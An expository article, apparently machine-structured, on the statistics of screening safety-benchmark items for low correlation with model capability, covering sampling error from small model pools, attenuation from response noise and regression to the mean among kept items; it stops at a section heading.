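# Selection bias when safety benchmark items are kept for their low estimated correlation with capability

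## How safety items are screened for dependence on capability

A safety benchmark is a set of prompts or tasks, called items, that researchers use to measure how safely an AI model behaves, such as whether it refuses to help with fraud or repeats a common falsehood. A scorer (a person, a fixed rule or another model) marks each response as safe (a pass) or unsafe (a fail), and a model's pass rate on an item is the share of its sampled responses that pass. Some researchers want a safety score that doesn't rise merely because a model is more capable. They can build one by testing many items on a group of models and keeping only the items whose pass rates seem unrelated to the models' general ability. When the group of models is small, this filter introduces a selection bias, because some items look unrelated to ability only by luck.

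### Why anyone wants such items

Suppose a developer trains a larger model without doing any safety work, and its score on a truthfulness benchmark rises by ten points. The developer can then advertise the larger model as safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave this practice its name and found that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined correlated closely with general capability. Researchers can't use such a benchmark to tell whether a new safety technique achieved more than a larger model would have, and it draws their effort towards problems that may go away as models grow.

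Some safe behaviour depends on ability. A model that cannot follow a long conversation, for example, will not notice that the conversation has turned into a request for a weapon. Discarding every item that tests such behaviour narrows what the benchmark covers. Ren and colleagues concede part of this objection, since in their view a low correlation with capability is little evidence that a benchmark is good.

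A gentler remedy would be a norm, such as comparing safety methods only when they are applied to the same model. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers would keep following such norms, because early work on robustness to corrupted images used metrics that controlled for capability, but follow-up work drifted back to metrics that did not. They would rather build the control into the benchmark, and they give the example of calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also reflects accuracy and has a 95.5% correlation with it across language models, compared with 20.1% for a measure that isolates calibration error. They therefore advise researchers to "design decorrelated benchmarks". Filtering items is the easy, mechanical way to follow that advice, though they did not do it themselves.

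### The 2024 method, for whole benchmarks

Ren and colleagues started from a table of results with one row for each of $m$ models and one column for each of $b$ capability benchmarks. They used twelve of these, among them tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each column to mean 0 and variance 1, so that no benchmark counted for more because its scores happened to spread wider, and called the result $B$. Then they took the first principal component, the single weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. A model's capability score is its position along that direction:

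$$c_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

This single score explained 70.8% of the variance in the twelve benchmarks across the 26 chat models. It ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

In the last step, they oriented every safety metric so that higher meant safer, then correlated each safety benchmark with the capability score across the models. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rank orders. To judge what counts as high, they noted that the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%, and that their own capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. They called anything below 40% low, a cutoff based on judgement rather than statistics.

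TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, had a correlation of 81.2% with capability. Two tests of social bias had correlations of 28.5% and 33.2%. Resistance to sycophancy, the habit of repeating a user's preferred answer, had a correlation of −66.8%, so more capable models tended to be more sycophantic. The sycophancy benchmark passes a threshold of "below 40%", which makes sense if the worry is safetywashing. But if the aim is a score unrelated to capability, the threshold needs a limit on both sides of zero, because −66.8% is as strong a correlation as +66.8%.

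The 26 models are long out of date, but the method is still in use. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) applied the same kind of check to persuasion tests on fifteen models and found correlations with capability ranging from −0.57 to 0.90. The negative correlation arose because more capable models more often declined to argue for a false claim. Summarizing a model's capability in one number also still looks reasonable. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) ran a factor analysis on 156 models and ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance.

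### The same screen, item by item

A whole benchmark is a blunt thing to accept or reject, because its items often pull in different directions. BBQ, a test of social stereotyping, has ambiguous questions, where the right answer is that nobody can tell, and disambiguated ones, where the text settles the matter. Ren and colleagues measured a capability correlation of −37.3% for the first kind and 76.8% for the second. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, looked inside HarmBench, a collection of requests for harmful content, and found that a statistical model with one underlying trait predicted unseen responses much worse than a model with two (a log-loss of 0.470 against 0.287, where lower is better). So it is natural to want to sort the items one at a time. The procedure goes like this:

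1. Assemble a model pool of $M$ models and compute a capability score $c_m$ for each, as above.
2. Run every model on every candidate item and fill in a table with $M$ rows and one column per item. The entry $p_{mj}$ is the pass rate of model $m$ on item $j$.
3. Discard items on which all models have the same pass rate, since a constant has no correlation with anything.
4. For each remaining column, compute the correlation with the capability score across the pool:

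$$r_j = \frac{\sum_m (p_{mj}-\bar p_j)(c_m-\bar c)}{\sqrt{\sum_m (p_{mj}-\bar p_j)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_m (c_m-\bar c)^2}}$$

5. Choose a keep band, a range around zero from $-k$ to $+k$, and keep the items whose $r_j$ falls inside it. Those items are the kept set.

The number $r_j$ is the item's estimated loading. The builder wants to know the item's capability loading, which is the correlation between its true pass rate and the capability score over the wider population of models, including models that nobody has tested or trained yet. The term "loading" comes from factor analysis, where it expresses how strongly an observed score depends on an underlying factor. With one standardised factor, it is the correlation between the two. The estimated loading equals the capability loading plus an error that comes from having only $M$ models.

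The keep band has to be a good deal narrower than 40%, because small dependences add up. If $n$ items each have loading $\lambda$ and share nothing except capability, their average correlates with capability at

$$\frac{n\lambda}{\sqrt{n^2\lambda^2 + n(1-\lambda^2)}}$$

If 100 items each have a loading of 0.10 and share nothing but capability, their average correlates with capability at 0.71, because averaging cancels out what is peculiar to each item and leaves what they have in common. Real safety items also share other things, such as a model's general readiness to refuse, and this lowers the correlation. If the items still correlate with one another at 0.3 after controlling for capability, the 100-item average correlates with capability at only about 0.18. Under the same assumption, 100 items with a loading of 0.30 would give a benchmark that correlates with capability at 0.49, above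 the 40% line, even though no single item looked especially bad.

### Slopes and discrimination parameters

A correlation measures how tightly pass rates follow capability, not how much they change. An item whose pass rate rises steadily with capability, but only from 0.97 to 0.99, has a correlation near 1 and almost no practical dependence on capability. The regression slope measures the size of the change. It equals the correlation multiplied by the spread of the pass rates and divided by the spread of the capability scores. Ren and colleagues regarded a benchmark as most open to abuse when correlation and slope were both high. In a LessWrong discussion titled *the bitter lesson for ai safety research*, one of the co-authors explained that they had mainly reported correlations to have a standard metric across benchmarks. The same co-author suggested that where scores barely vary between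 weak and strong models, targeted safety work may still produce a disproportionately large gain, whatever the correlation.

Item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many standardised exams, offers another version. Its two-parameter model gives the probability that model $m$ passes item $j$ as

$$P(x_{mj}=1) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m - b_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

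Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model passes half the time. The discrimination $a_j$ determines how steeply the probability of passing rises around that point. In safety work, $\theta_m$ is usually a safety trait that the analyst infers from the responses themselves. If the capability score replaces it, $a_j$ becomes a capability loading on another scale, where zero means a flat curve. A version with several abilities per model gives each item a separate discrimination for each ability. An item can then be steep in safety and flat in capability, which is what builders of decorrelated benchmarks want.

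In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) stabilised their estimates with a log-normal prior on each item's discrimination, $a_j$, which forces it above zero. That is sensible when all items are supposed to measure the same trait in the same direction, but a screen for items with discrimination near zero would have to let $a_j$ go negative.

### What builders have done so far

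No published safety benchmark seems to have dropped items because they correlated with capability. So there is no record of how many models were used to estimate those correlations, or of anyone re-testing the kept items on models that weren't used to select them.

The nearest case is *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which fitted the version of the model with several abilities to 100 AI models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. It found two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning. BBQ scores correlated at 0.85 with reasoning and at −0.06 with safety. Ai2 then ranked the questions and kept those that best separated strong models from weak ones while preserving a mix of difficulties. A tenth of the questions gave nearly the same results for the models. This method selects questions for how much information they give about an ability, so a safety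 question could be kept even if it also depends on reasoning. The announcement does not report re-testing the kept questions on models outside the original 100.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tries to separate a model's honesty from its accuracy, uses a related screen. One variant leaves out examples on which the tested model holds no belief, so that small models do not score as more honest because they know less. This exclusion is made separately for each model, based on what it appears to believe, and does not use correlations across models. Filters for capability benchmarks usually do the opposite and favor questions that track capability. *Benchmark^2* (2026), for example, penalizes a question when a larger model fails it and a smaller one from the same family passes.

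Still, the data needed for a capability screen are now available. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents a public archive of more than 160,000 items with individual responses, and running the screen on such a table takes a few lines of code. The difficulty is that these tables tend to have many items but few models. Rivera and colleagues describe their psychometric analysis of safety evaluations as the largest so far, and it covers 192 models and 5,067 usable items, after they removed items that went unanswered or that every model passed or every model failed. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, covered 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, with 53 models. Stewart and colleagues had 81 models for 398 HarmBench items. Datasets in the public archive have between 11 and 252 models each, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell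 (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, compared five safety benchmarks on 13 models.

Human testing datasets, by contrast, tend to have thousands of test-takers, as Rivera and colleagues note, and far fewer items than AI benchmarks. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that the standard estimation tools were developed with data of that kind. They add that the abilities of AI models may be skewed or clustered, so even the number of models can make a study's sample seem more informative than it is. Desai and colleagues, for example, drew their 53 models from 31 families, and models from the same family tend to behave alike.

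### A worked example

In an invented example, a builder has 30 models, a few more than Ren and colleagues had, and 2,000 candidate items. The items' true capability loadings follow a normal distribution with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.15, so most items have positive loadings and a few have slightly negative ones. The builder keeps items whose estimated correlation with capability falls within ±0.10. Each model is sampled so many times on each item that the pass rates are practically exact, which leaves the small number of models as the only source of error. This assumption is generous, since Rivera and colleagues collected one response per model and item.

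With these numbers, about 175 of the 2,000 items have a capability loading inside the keep band. About eight are below it, and the rest, more than 1,800, are above it. A builder who knew the true loadings would keep only the 175.

The builder knows only the estimated loadings, though, and has to apply the keep band to those. Items are therefore kept either because their true capability loading is close to zero or because error on these 30 models pushed the estimate there, and the builder cannot tell which from the estimates alone.

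## Why an item's estimated loading is noisy when few models are tested

An item's estimated loading can differ from its capability loading because the builder tests only some of the models that exist or will exist, and collects only a few responses per item from each. The builder also tests every item on the same models, so anything unusual about those models shifts many estimates in the same direction. Adding more items to the table is easy, but it doesn't fix any of these problems.

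### The draw of models

Suppose the 30 models in the running example include three small ones whose developers trained them to refuse almost anything. On an item about fraud, these three make the weak models in the pool look safer than weak models usually are, so the item's estimated loading comes out lower than its capability loading. Three unusually unsafe small models would make the estimate too high instead. Either error can occur without anyone making a mistake, because three models out of 30 are enough to shift the estimate.

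The standard error is the typical size of this miss over many imagined pools of the same size. If capability scores and pass rates are roughly normally distributed and the pool is a random sample of models, an item with capability loading $\rho_j$ has

$$\mathrm{SE}(r_j) \approx \frac{1-\rho_j^2}{\sqrt{M-1}}$$

The square root comes from averaging. Once both columns have mean 0 and variance 1, $r_j$ is roughly the average of $M$ products, one per model, and an average of $M$ independent numbers varies in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$. The numerator is there because a strong correlation confines the models to a narrow strip around a line, which leaves less room for accidents. A typical item in the running example has a loading of 0.30, so its standard error is

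$$\frac{1-0.30^2}{\sqrt{29}} = \frac{0.91}{5.39} \approx 0.17$$

The true loadings in the example have a standard deviation of 0.15, so the estimation error is larger than the real differences between items. An item with a true loading of 0.30 gets an estimate inside the keep band of ±0.10 a little more than one time in ten. An item with a true loading of zero, which the builder most wants to keep, gets an estimate outside the band about 60% of the time.

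Published variants of the formula differ little at this sample size. Gnambs, in *A Brief Note on the Standard Error of the Pearson Correlation*, recommends $\sqrt{M-3}$ in the denominator, which gives 0.175. Small samples also bias the estimate slightly towards zero, but too little to matter here. For a true Pearson correlation (the ordinary one defined earlier) of 0.20 and a sample size of 20, de Winter, Gosling and Potter (2016), in *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*, give an average estimate of 0.195. Spearman's correlation is a little noisier than Pearson's on normally distributed data, but steadier when a few extreme values dominate, with a standard deviation up to about 20% lower. It therefore helps if one model has a pass rate far from all the others, but it reduces noise much less than testing 300 models instead of 30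 would.

For an interval around a single estimate, the usual tool is Fisher's z-transformation, which stretches the correlation scale near its ends so that the error has about the same size everywhere:

$$z_j = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+r_j}{1-r_j}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(z_j) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{M-3}}$$

*Comparing Seventeen Interval Estimates for a Bivariate Normal Correlation Coefficient* (2014) describes how to compute the interval by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors on the $z$ scale and transforming the two ends back. The table shows the intervals at several pool sizes for an item with an estimated loading of 0.05, which is well inside the keep band. The pool size of 30 comes from the running example, and the others come from safety studies described earlier.

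| Models in the pool | Standard error at a loading of 0.30 | 95% interval around an estimate of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.26 | −0.52 to 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.17 | −0.32 to 0.40 |
| 53 | 0.13 | −0.22 to 0.32 |
| 192 | 0.07 | −0.09 to 0.19 |

With 30 models, an item that looks unrelated to capability may well have a true loading of 0.3. The builder would need about 385 models to shrink the interval to the width of the keep band, but the largest dataset in the public archive of item-level results has 252.

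All of this assumes a random sample of independent models, which nobody has. Benchmark builders test the models they can get, and related models provide less information than the same number of independent ones. For example, the 1,000 leaderboard models in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) cover only 50 combinations of base family and size.

### The draw of responses

The running example assumes practically exact pass rates. Real evaluations often collect one response per model and item, or a handful. Write $\pi_{mj}$ for the true pass rate of model $m$ on item $j$, the share of safe responses over endless sampling. With $k$ independent responses, the observed pass rate $p_{mj}$ scatters around $\pi_{mj}$ with binomial variance $\pi_{mj}(1-\pi_{mj})/k$. Across models, the two sources of spread add up:

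$$\mathrm{Var}(p_{mj}) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\pi_{mj})}_{v_j} + \frac{1}{k}\,\underbrace{\mathrm{E}\big[\pi_{mj}(1-\pi_{mj})\big]}_{w_j}$$

The sampling noise has nothing to do with capability, so it leaves the covariance between pass rate and capability score alone. It does inflate the spread of the pass rates, and that spread sits in the denominator of the correlation. The correlation therefore shrinks:

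$$\rho_j^{\text{obs}} = \rho_j\,\sqrt{\frac{v_j}{v_j + w_j/k}}$$

This shrinkage is called attenuation. The fraction under the root is the item's reliability, the share of its observed variance that reflects real differences between models.

If an item's true pass rates average 0.7 across models with a standard deviation of 0.2, then $v_j = 0.04$ and $w_j = 0.17$. Suppose also that its true correlation with capability is 0.6, which is far too high for a decorrelated benchmark. With one response per model, the reliability is $0.04/0.21 = 0.19$ and the correlation appears as $0.6 \times 0.44 = 0.26$. With ten responses, the reliability rises to $0.04/0.057 = 0.70$ and the correlation appears as 0.50. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 takes about 38 responses per model.

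Attenuation pulls the estimate towards zero, however many models the builder tests. The error from the draw of models is different because it can push the estimate either way, and it shrinks as the pool grows. If the builder tested a million models with one response each, the estimate for this item would be very close to 0.26, which is still too low.

Errors that pull an estimated correlation toward zero are the worst kind for a screen that keeps items with low correlations. With 30 models and exact pass rates, an item with a true correlation of 0.6 falls in the keep band in about one in a thousand pools. This rises to about one in a hundred when pass rates are estimated from ten responses per model, and about one in six with a single response. The screen is therefore more likely to keep items with noisy measurements.

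Test builders usually prefer items that correlate well with the other items. *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, a set of guidelines for building questionnaires, treats a correlation below 0.30 between an item and the rest of the scale as a reason to consider dropping the item. That rule works against noisy items because noise lowers the correlation. A capability screen keeps the items with low correlations, so it favors badly measured items over well measured ones.

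Sampling noise can hide an item's dependence on capability, but averaging over many items cancels that noise and reveals the dependence. A benchmark builder could therefore screen every item using one response from each model, find no worrying correlation with capability, and still publish a total score that follows capability closely.

One correction is to divide the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability. This removes the bias on average but increases the standard error, which rises from 0.17 to about 0.40 for the item above with one response per model. Estimating the reliability also requires repeated responses, because we cannot tell from a single pass or fail per model how much of the spread is noise. The beta-binomial model is one way to separate that noise from real differences between models. According to *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), researchers already use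 it for repeated runs of one fixed system over many prompts. A screen would need to apply it to repeated runs of many models on one item.

Noise in the capability score shrinks the correlation in the same way, but usually by much less, because the score pools hundreds or thousands of questions. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 runs of AI coding agents on 500 tasks and found a reliability of 0.99 for the agents' estimated abilities. At that reliability, noise in the score shrinks a correlation by half a percent of its size.

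Scoring responses as pass or fail lowers an item's correlation with capability even at temperature zero, where repeating a query returns nearly the same answer. At this setting, which Rivera and colleagues used to collect their single responses, a model gives its most likely response instead of sampling one. The correlation still falls because a model that is barely on the safe side gets the same mark as one that would never misbehave. If the underlying tendency is normally distributed and half the models pass, capability's correlation with the 0/1 marks is 0.80 times its correlation with the tendency. If 95% pass, the factor is 0.47. For two-valued items, the questionnaire guidelines recommend the biserial correlation. This statistic is meant to correct for the loss by assuming that a normally distributed variable underlies the marks.

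### Items that nearly every model passes or fails

Attenuation is worst for items that nearly every model passes or nearly every model fails. If an item's true pass rates average 0.97 across models with a standard deviation of 0.03, their variance is only 0.0009, while the binomial variance of a single response averages 0.028. If the item's true correlation with capability is again 0.6, the expected estimate is 0.11 with one response per model and 0.30 with ten. To reach a reliability of 0.9, the builder would need about 280 responses from every model to this item.

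The screening procedure discards items on which all models have the same pass rate, but their near neighbours stay in. With one response each, suppose that 29 of the 30 models pass an item and one fails. The estimated loading then depends entirely on which model failed:

$$r_j = -\frac{\text{capability of the failing model, in standard deviations from the pool's mean}}{\sqrt{M-1}}$$

If the failing model is one standard deviation below average in capability, the estimated loading is 0.19. If the model is within about half a standard deviation of average, which happens by chance roughly 40% of the time, the builder keeps the item. With Spearman's correlation, the estimate cannot exceed 0.31 even if the weakest model in the pool is the one that fails, so the item cannot appear strongly related to capability in this pool, whatever its true loading is.

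Rivera and colleagues note that safety benchmarks contain many items that nearly every model passes or nearly every model fails. In the coding benchmark that Bulut analysed, 27 of the 500 tasks went unsolved in every run. The questionnaire guidelines require removing items with variance close to zero. A capability screen needs to apply the same rule before it uses the correlations. Otherwise it will keep many items that seem unrelated to capability only because their results hardly vary between models.

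A ceiling can also hide a correlation between whole benchmarks. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested models on harmful requests wrapped in a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. With a single jailbreak template, 11 of 22 models refused every request. The correlation between this score and AgentHarm, which measures whether an agent carries out harmful multi-step tasks, was 0.50 after adjusting for general knowledge. When they averaged over three templates, no model was at the ceiling, and the correlation was 0.72. This rise is consistent with the ceiling having attenuated the first correlation, though some of it may come from the wider range of jailbreaks.

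### Errors that items share

So far each item's error could have been its own affair. It isn't, because every column of the table uses the same models. Suppose that pass rates depend on capability $c$ and also on a safety trait $s$, such as a general readiness to refuse, and that the two are unrelated in the wider population of models. With all variables standardised, item $j$ follows

$$\pi_{mj} = \lambda_j c_m + a_j s_m + e_{mj}$$

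where $\lambda_j$ is the capability loading, $a_j$ the loading on the safety trait and $e_{mj}$ whatever is peculiar to that model and item. In a pool of 30 models, $c$ and $s$ will almost never be exactly uncorrelated. Their chance correlation $r_{cs}$ has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{29} = 0.19$, and it leaks into every estimate:

$$r_j \approx \lambda_j + a_j\, r_{cs} + \text{error of item } j \text{ alone}$$

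If the items load 0.4 on the safety trait, the shared term is typically about $0.4 \times 0.19 \approx 0.07$, which is most of the half-width of the keep band. When the stronger models in the pool happen to be less cautious, $r_{cs}$ is negative and all the estimates drop together, so items with positive capability loadings look more acceptable than they are.

For any single item, this shared error is a small part of the total, about 16% of the error variance if the capability loading is near zero. The separate errors of 2,000 items average out to about 0.004, but the shared error stays at 0.07 however many items the builder adds. It is also hard to detect from the results, because it shifts the whole histogram of estimated loadings without changing its shape. Comparing two halves of the items would not reveal the shift either, because both halves have it.

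Safety items do share traits of this kind. Rivera and colleagues analysed eight safety benchmarks and found that three factors (refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm) explained 77% of the variance between models' scores. Models' scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two collections of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look dangerous, correlated with both at around −0.7. If the strict models in a pool happened to be weak, refusal items would therefore have lower estimated loadings and over-refusal items would have higher ones. A benchmark builder could mistake that pattern for a general finding about capability, when it is specific to the pool.

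### What happens when the pool grows

Wang and colleagues tracked how their correlations changed as they added models. One of their tests was R-Judge, in which a model reads transcripts of AI agents and decides whether each one is unsafe. Specificity on this test is the share of harmless transcripts that the model recognises as harmless. Across seven models, specificity had a rank correlation of −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off between judging well and behaving well. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from those 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in size, positive or negative, which is about what chance would produce if the two scores were unrelated.

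The other reversal concerns capability directly. The specificity score's correlation with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, was 0.85 on the first nine models and 0.16 on 20. Fisher's interval around the nine-model estimate runs from roughly 0.43 to 0.97, which excludes the later value, so ordinary sampling error is a poor explanation. The first nine models weren't a random sample, and the result may have been noticed because it was so large, which would also introduce selection bias. The 18-model figure is also uncertain. Leaving out each of the eight developers in turn gave values from −0.22 to +0.39.

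These correlations are between whole benchmarks, each averaged over dozens or hundreds of tasks. Averaging removes most of the response noise, so the instability comes mainly from which models were in the pool. A single item's loading, estimated on the same models, is subject to the same instability and is also attenuated by response noise. If a pool is too small to settle one correlation between benchmarks, there is little reason to trust the 2,000 item correlations estimated from it.

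### Simulations with known item parameters

Nobody knows the true loadings in real data, so the size of the error has to be estimated from theory or simulation. Jiang and colleagues took item parameters and capability distributions from six widely used language-model benchmarks and generated artificial results under three item response models. Across 18,000 simulated conditions, they checked how well four estimation methods, ranging from classical maximum likelihood to a neural network, recovered the original values. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The faster methods could handle large benchmarks, but their conclusions about items and rankings could be unreliable when the set of models was small or its abilities were far from normally distributed. Bulut reports that the study recovered item parameters poorly with 30 test-takers, which is the size of the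 pool in the running example.

Jiang and colleagues also recommend a simulation check, which Bulut used and any benchmark builder can copy. The builder fits a model to the real results, simulates new results from it with the same number of test-takers and items, and sees whether the analysis recovers the model's parameters. If the analysis can't recover the loadings used in the simulation, there is little reason to trust its estimates from real data.

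Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, ran simulations that varied the number of items and the number of models separately. When they held the number of models at 1,000 and raised the number of items from 200 to 5,000, the estimates of the models' abilities improved, but the estimates of the items' discrimination and easiness barely did. The item estimates improved when they held the items fixed and raised the number of models over the same range. This is because a new item adds information about every model but none about how the existing items behave. The simulations did not cover the hardest case for a screen, a small pool of models with many item loadings near zero. The smallest pool had 200 models, more than most safety studies have, and all the default items had clearly positive discrimination.

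They also had trouble with near-constant items. A standard software package failed to return estimates at 2,000 and 5,000 items, which they attribute to response patterns with almost no variation or to pairs of items with nearly identical patterns. Priors can stabilise such a fit, but they pull the estimates towards values chosen in advance. A correlation screen gives no warning of the problem, because it returns a number for every item that isn't perfectly constant. For a near-constant item, that number is likely to be small.

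### Scoring by probabilities

For some items, the builder doesn't need to sample responses. If a multiple-choice item forces the model to answer with a single letter, the software running the model can often report the probability of each letter. A single query then gives the probability of the safe answer, which is the true pass rate for sampled answers. In the earlier example, the measured correlation would be the full 0.6 instead of 0.26.

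Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, compared the two scoring formats in simulations with 100 items. When they started with 100 models scored as right or wrong, adding 50 models scored by probability reduced the uncertainty of the item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 scored as right or wrong. Adding a few models scored as right or wrong to 100 scored by probability made the estimates worse at first, because their method gave the noisier right-or-wrong scores the same weight. They chose how variable the probability scores were without fitting this to any real system, so the comparison of 50 models to 100 is an illustration.

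The estimate still depends on which models were drawn. In the same simulations, the uncertainty of the item parameters fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{M}$ regardless of how the responses were scored. Takayama and Shimizu write that querying the same model again may reduce the noise but adds no independent respondent. With 30 models and perfect probabilities, the standard error is still 0.17, as in the running example, which assumed exact pass rates.

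Probability scores may also measure something slightly different from behaviour. Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 models on two public leaderboards, one recording probabilities and the other recording whether the generated answer was correct. The generated answers tended to give higher ability estimates, and much of the gap closed when they counted only each model's most probable option. The two leaderboards also used different prompts. For safety benchmarks, the format of the items is a larger obstacle. A refusal written in free text has no single answer letter, some providers do not release probabilities, and a model that reasons at length before it answers has no simple answer probability. For those items, the builder has to sample answers repeatedly.

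## Regression to the mean among the items that are kept

Errors of 0.17 in either direction have little effect on an average over all 2,000 candidate items in the running example, because overestimates and underestimates roughly cancel. They no longer cancel after screening, because the screen keeps an item when its true loading and its error add up to nearly zero. If most true loadings are positive, most of the kept items have negative errors.

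Some items with an estimated loading of exactly zero have a true loading of +0.15 and an error of −0.15, and others have a true loading of −0.15 and an error of +0.15. The two errors are equally likely, but in a population with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.15, a true loading of +0.15 is about 55 times as common as one of −0.15. So nearly all of these items were estimated at zero because an error hid some dependence on capability. On new models the old errors don't recur, and the items' average estimate regresses towards the mean, rising towards 0.30 but not reaching it.

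The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives a well-known example from baseball. It lists the batting averages (the share of tries that end in a hit) of 18 major-league players after 45 tries each in the 1970 season. The eight weakest had hit on 20.6% of their tries. Over the rest of the season, about 370 more tries each, the same eight hit on 26.4%, almost exactly the average for all 18. The six best fell from 34.8% to 28.1%, so most of the early difference between the two groups was luck.

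Statisticians usually worry about the top of a list of estimates. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) describes how the largest few are likely to overshoot their true values, and treats this selection bias as regression to the mean. A capability screen keeps items with estimated loadings near zero, which is near the bottom of the list when the typical loading is 0.30.

### The algebra

Write $\lambda_j$ for the capability loading of item $j$ and $x_j$ for its estimated loading. Suppose that the loadings follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, and that each estimate adds an independent normal error with variance $s^2$:

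$$\lambda_j \sim N(\mu, \tau^2), \qquad x_j \mid \lambda_j \sim N(\lambda_j, s^2)$$

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a loading $\lambda$ given an estimate $x$ is proportional to how common that loading is, multiplied by how often it would produce that estimate:

$$p(\lambda \mid x) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\lambda-\mu)^2}{2\tau^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-\lambda)^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

The combined exponent is quadratic in $\lambda$, so the result is again a normal distribution, and its mean is at its peak. At the peak the derivative of the exponent is zero, which gives

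$$\frac{x-\lambda}{s^2} = \frac{\lambda-\mu}{\tau^2}$$

Solving for $\lambda$ yields the expected true loading:

$$\mathrm{E}[\lambda \mid x] = \mu + B\,(x-\mu), \qquad B = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}$$

The variance around that expectation is $Bs^2$. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives the same formulas for any collection of normal estimates.

$B$ is the shrinkage factor, the share of the variance in estimated loadings that reflects real differences between items. It is also the share of an item's distance from the average that will, on average, survive on new models. In the running example, $\tau^2 = 0.15^2 = 0.0225$ and $s^2 = 0.169^2 = 0.0286$, so

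$$B = \frac{0.0225}{0.0225 + 0.0286} \approx 0.44$$

An item with an estimated loading of exactly zero is 0.30 below the average. On average, only 44% of that distance reflects a true difference, so the item's expected loading is $0.30 - 0.44 \times 0.30 \approx 0.17$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.44} \times 0.17 \approx 0.11$. Its true loading could plausibly be from −0.05 to 0.39.

The bias at a given estimate is the difference between the expected loading and the estimate itself:

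$$\mathrm{E}[\lambda \mid x] - x = (1-B)(\mu - x)$$

The bias therefore grows with the share of noise in the estimates and with how far an item's estimate is from the average across all items. It doesn't depend on how many items are screened, so screening 20,000 candidates instead of 2,000 would give the builder ten times as many kept items with the same average bias.

### Kelley's formula for test scores

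Psychologists met the same problem when they tried to infer a student's knowledge from one exam. According to the essay *Regression To The Mean Fallacies*, Truman Lee Kelley was one of the first to point out what regression to the mean implies for testing, in books from 1923, 1927 and 1947. Kelley's formula estimates a person's true score, the average over endless repetitions of the test, from one observed score $X$:

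$$\hat T = R\,X + (1-R)\,\bar X$$

Here $\bar X$ is the group's average score and $R$ is the test's reliability, which is the variance of true scores divided by the variance of observed scores. If the class average is 70 and the reliability is 0.8, a student who scores 50 has an estimated true score of 54, and one who scores 90 has an estimated true score of 86.

Kelley's formula becomes the one above, with $R = B$, when items replace students and estimated loadings replace exam scores. *The Geometry of Informativeness* (2026) proves this identity for medical and social trials that run at several sites, where the weight on a site's own result equals the reliability of that result. It draws the relation as a right triangle whose squared sides are variances. In the running example, the short sides are the standard deviations of the real differences between items (0.15) and of the error (0.17),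 and the long side is the standard deviation of the estimated loadings (0.23). $B$ is the share of the squared long side that comes from the real differences.

This reliability, $B$, concerns differences between items, whereas the reliability of a single item's pass rates concerns differences between models and depends on how many responses the builder samples. In the running example, $B$ would still be 0.44 even if the builder sampled unlimited responses from every model.

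Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, explains why the result seems paradoxical. A test is unbiased because the observed scores of people with the same true score average out to that true score, yet the true scores of people with the same observed score average out to something nearer the group mean. Under the standard theory, errors average zero in any subgroup that was not chosen by its observed scores. A capability screen does not meet this condition, because it chooses items by their estimated correlations, which play the role of observed scores. A builder therefore cannot conclude that the average over 300 kept items is very accurate just because each correlation is an (almost) unbiased estimate.

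Reliability also has an older definition, the correlation between scores on two equivalent versions of a test. If the builder estimated all 2,000 loadings again on an equivalent second pool of 30 models, the two sets of estimates would correlate at about 0.44.

Rivera and colleagues ran a similar comparison on real safety items, but selected for high values instead of low ones. They split their models into two halves, fitted an item response model to each half without a stabilising prior, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, those items retained 28% of their fitted discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. Some of this drop is specific to discrimination parameters, whose estimates can grow without limit when an item happens to split a small set of models perfectly. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so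 the loss for a capability screen should be smaller.

### The kept set in the running example

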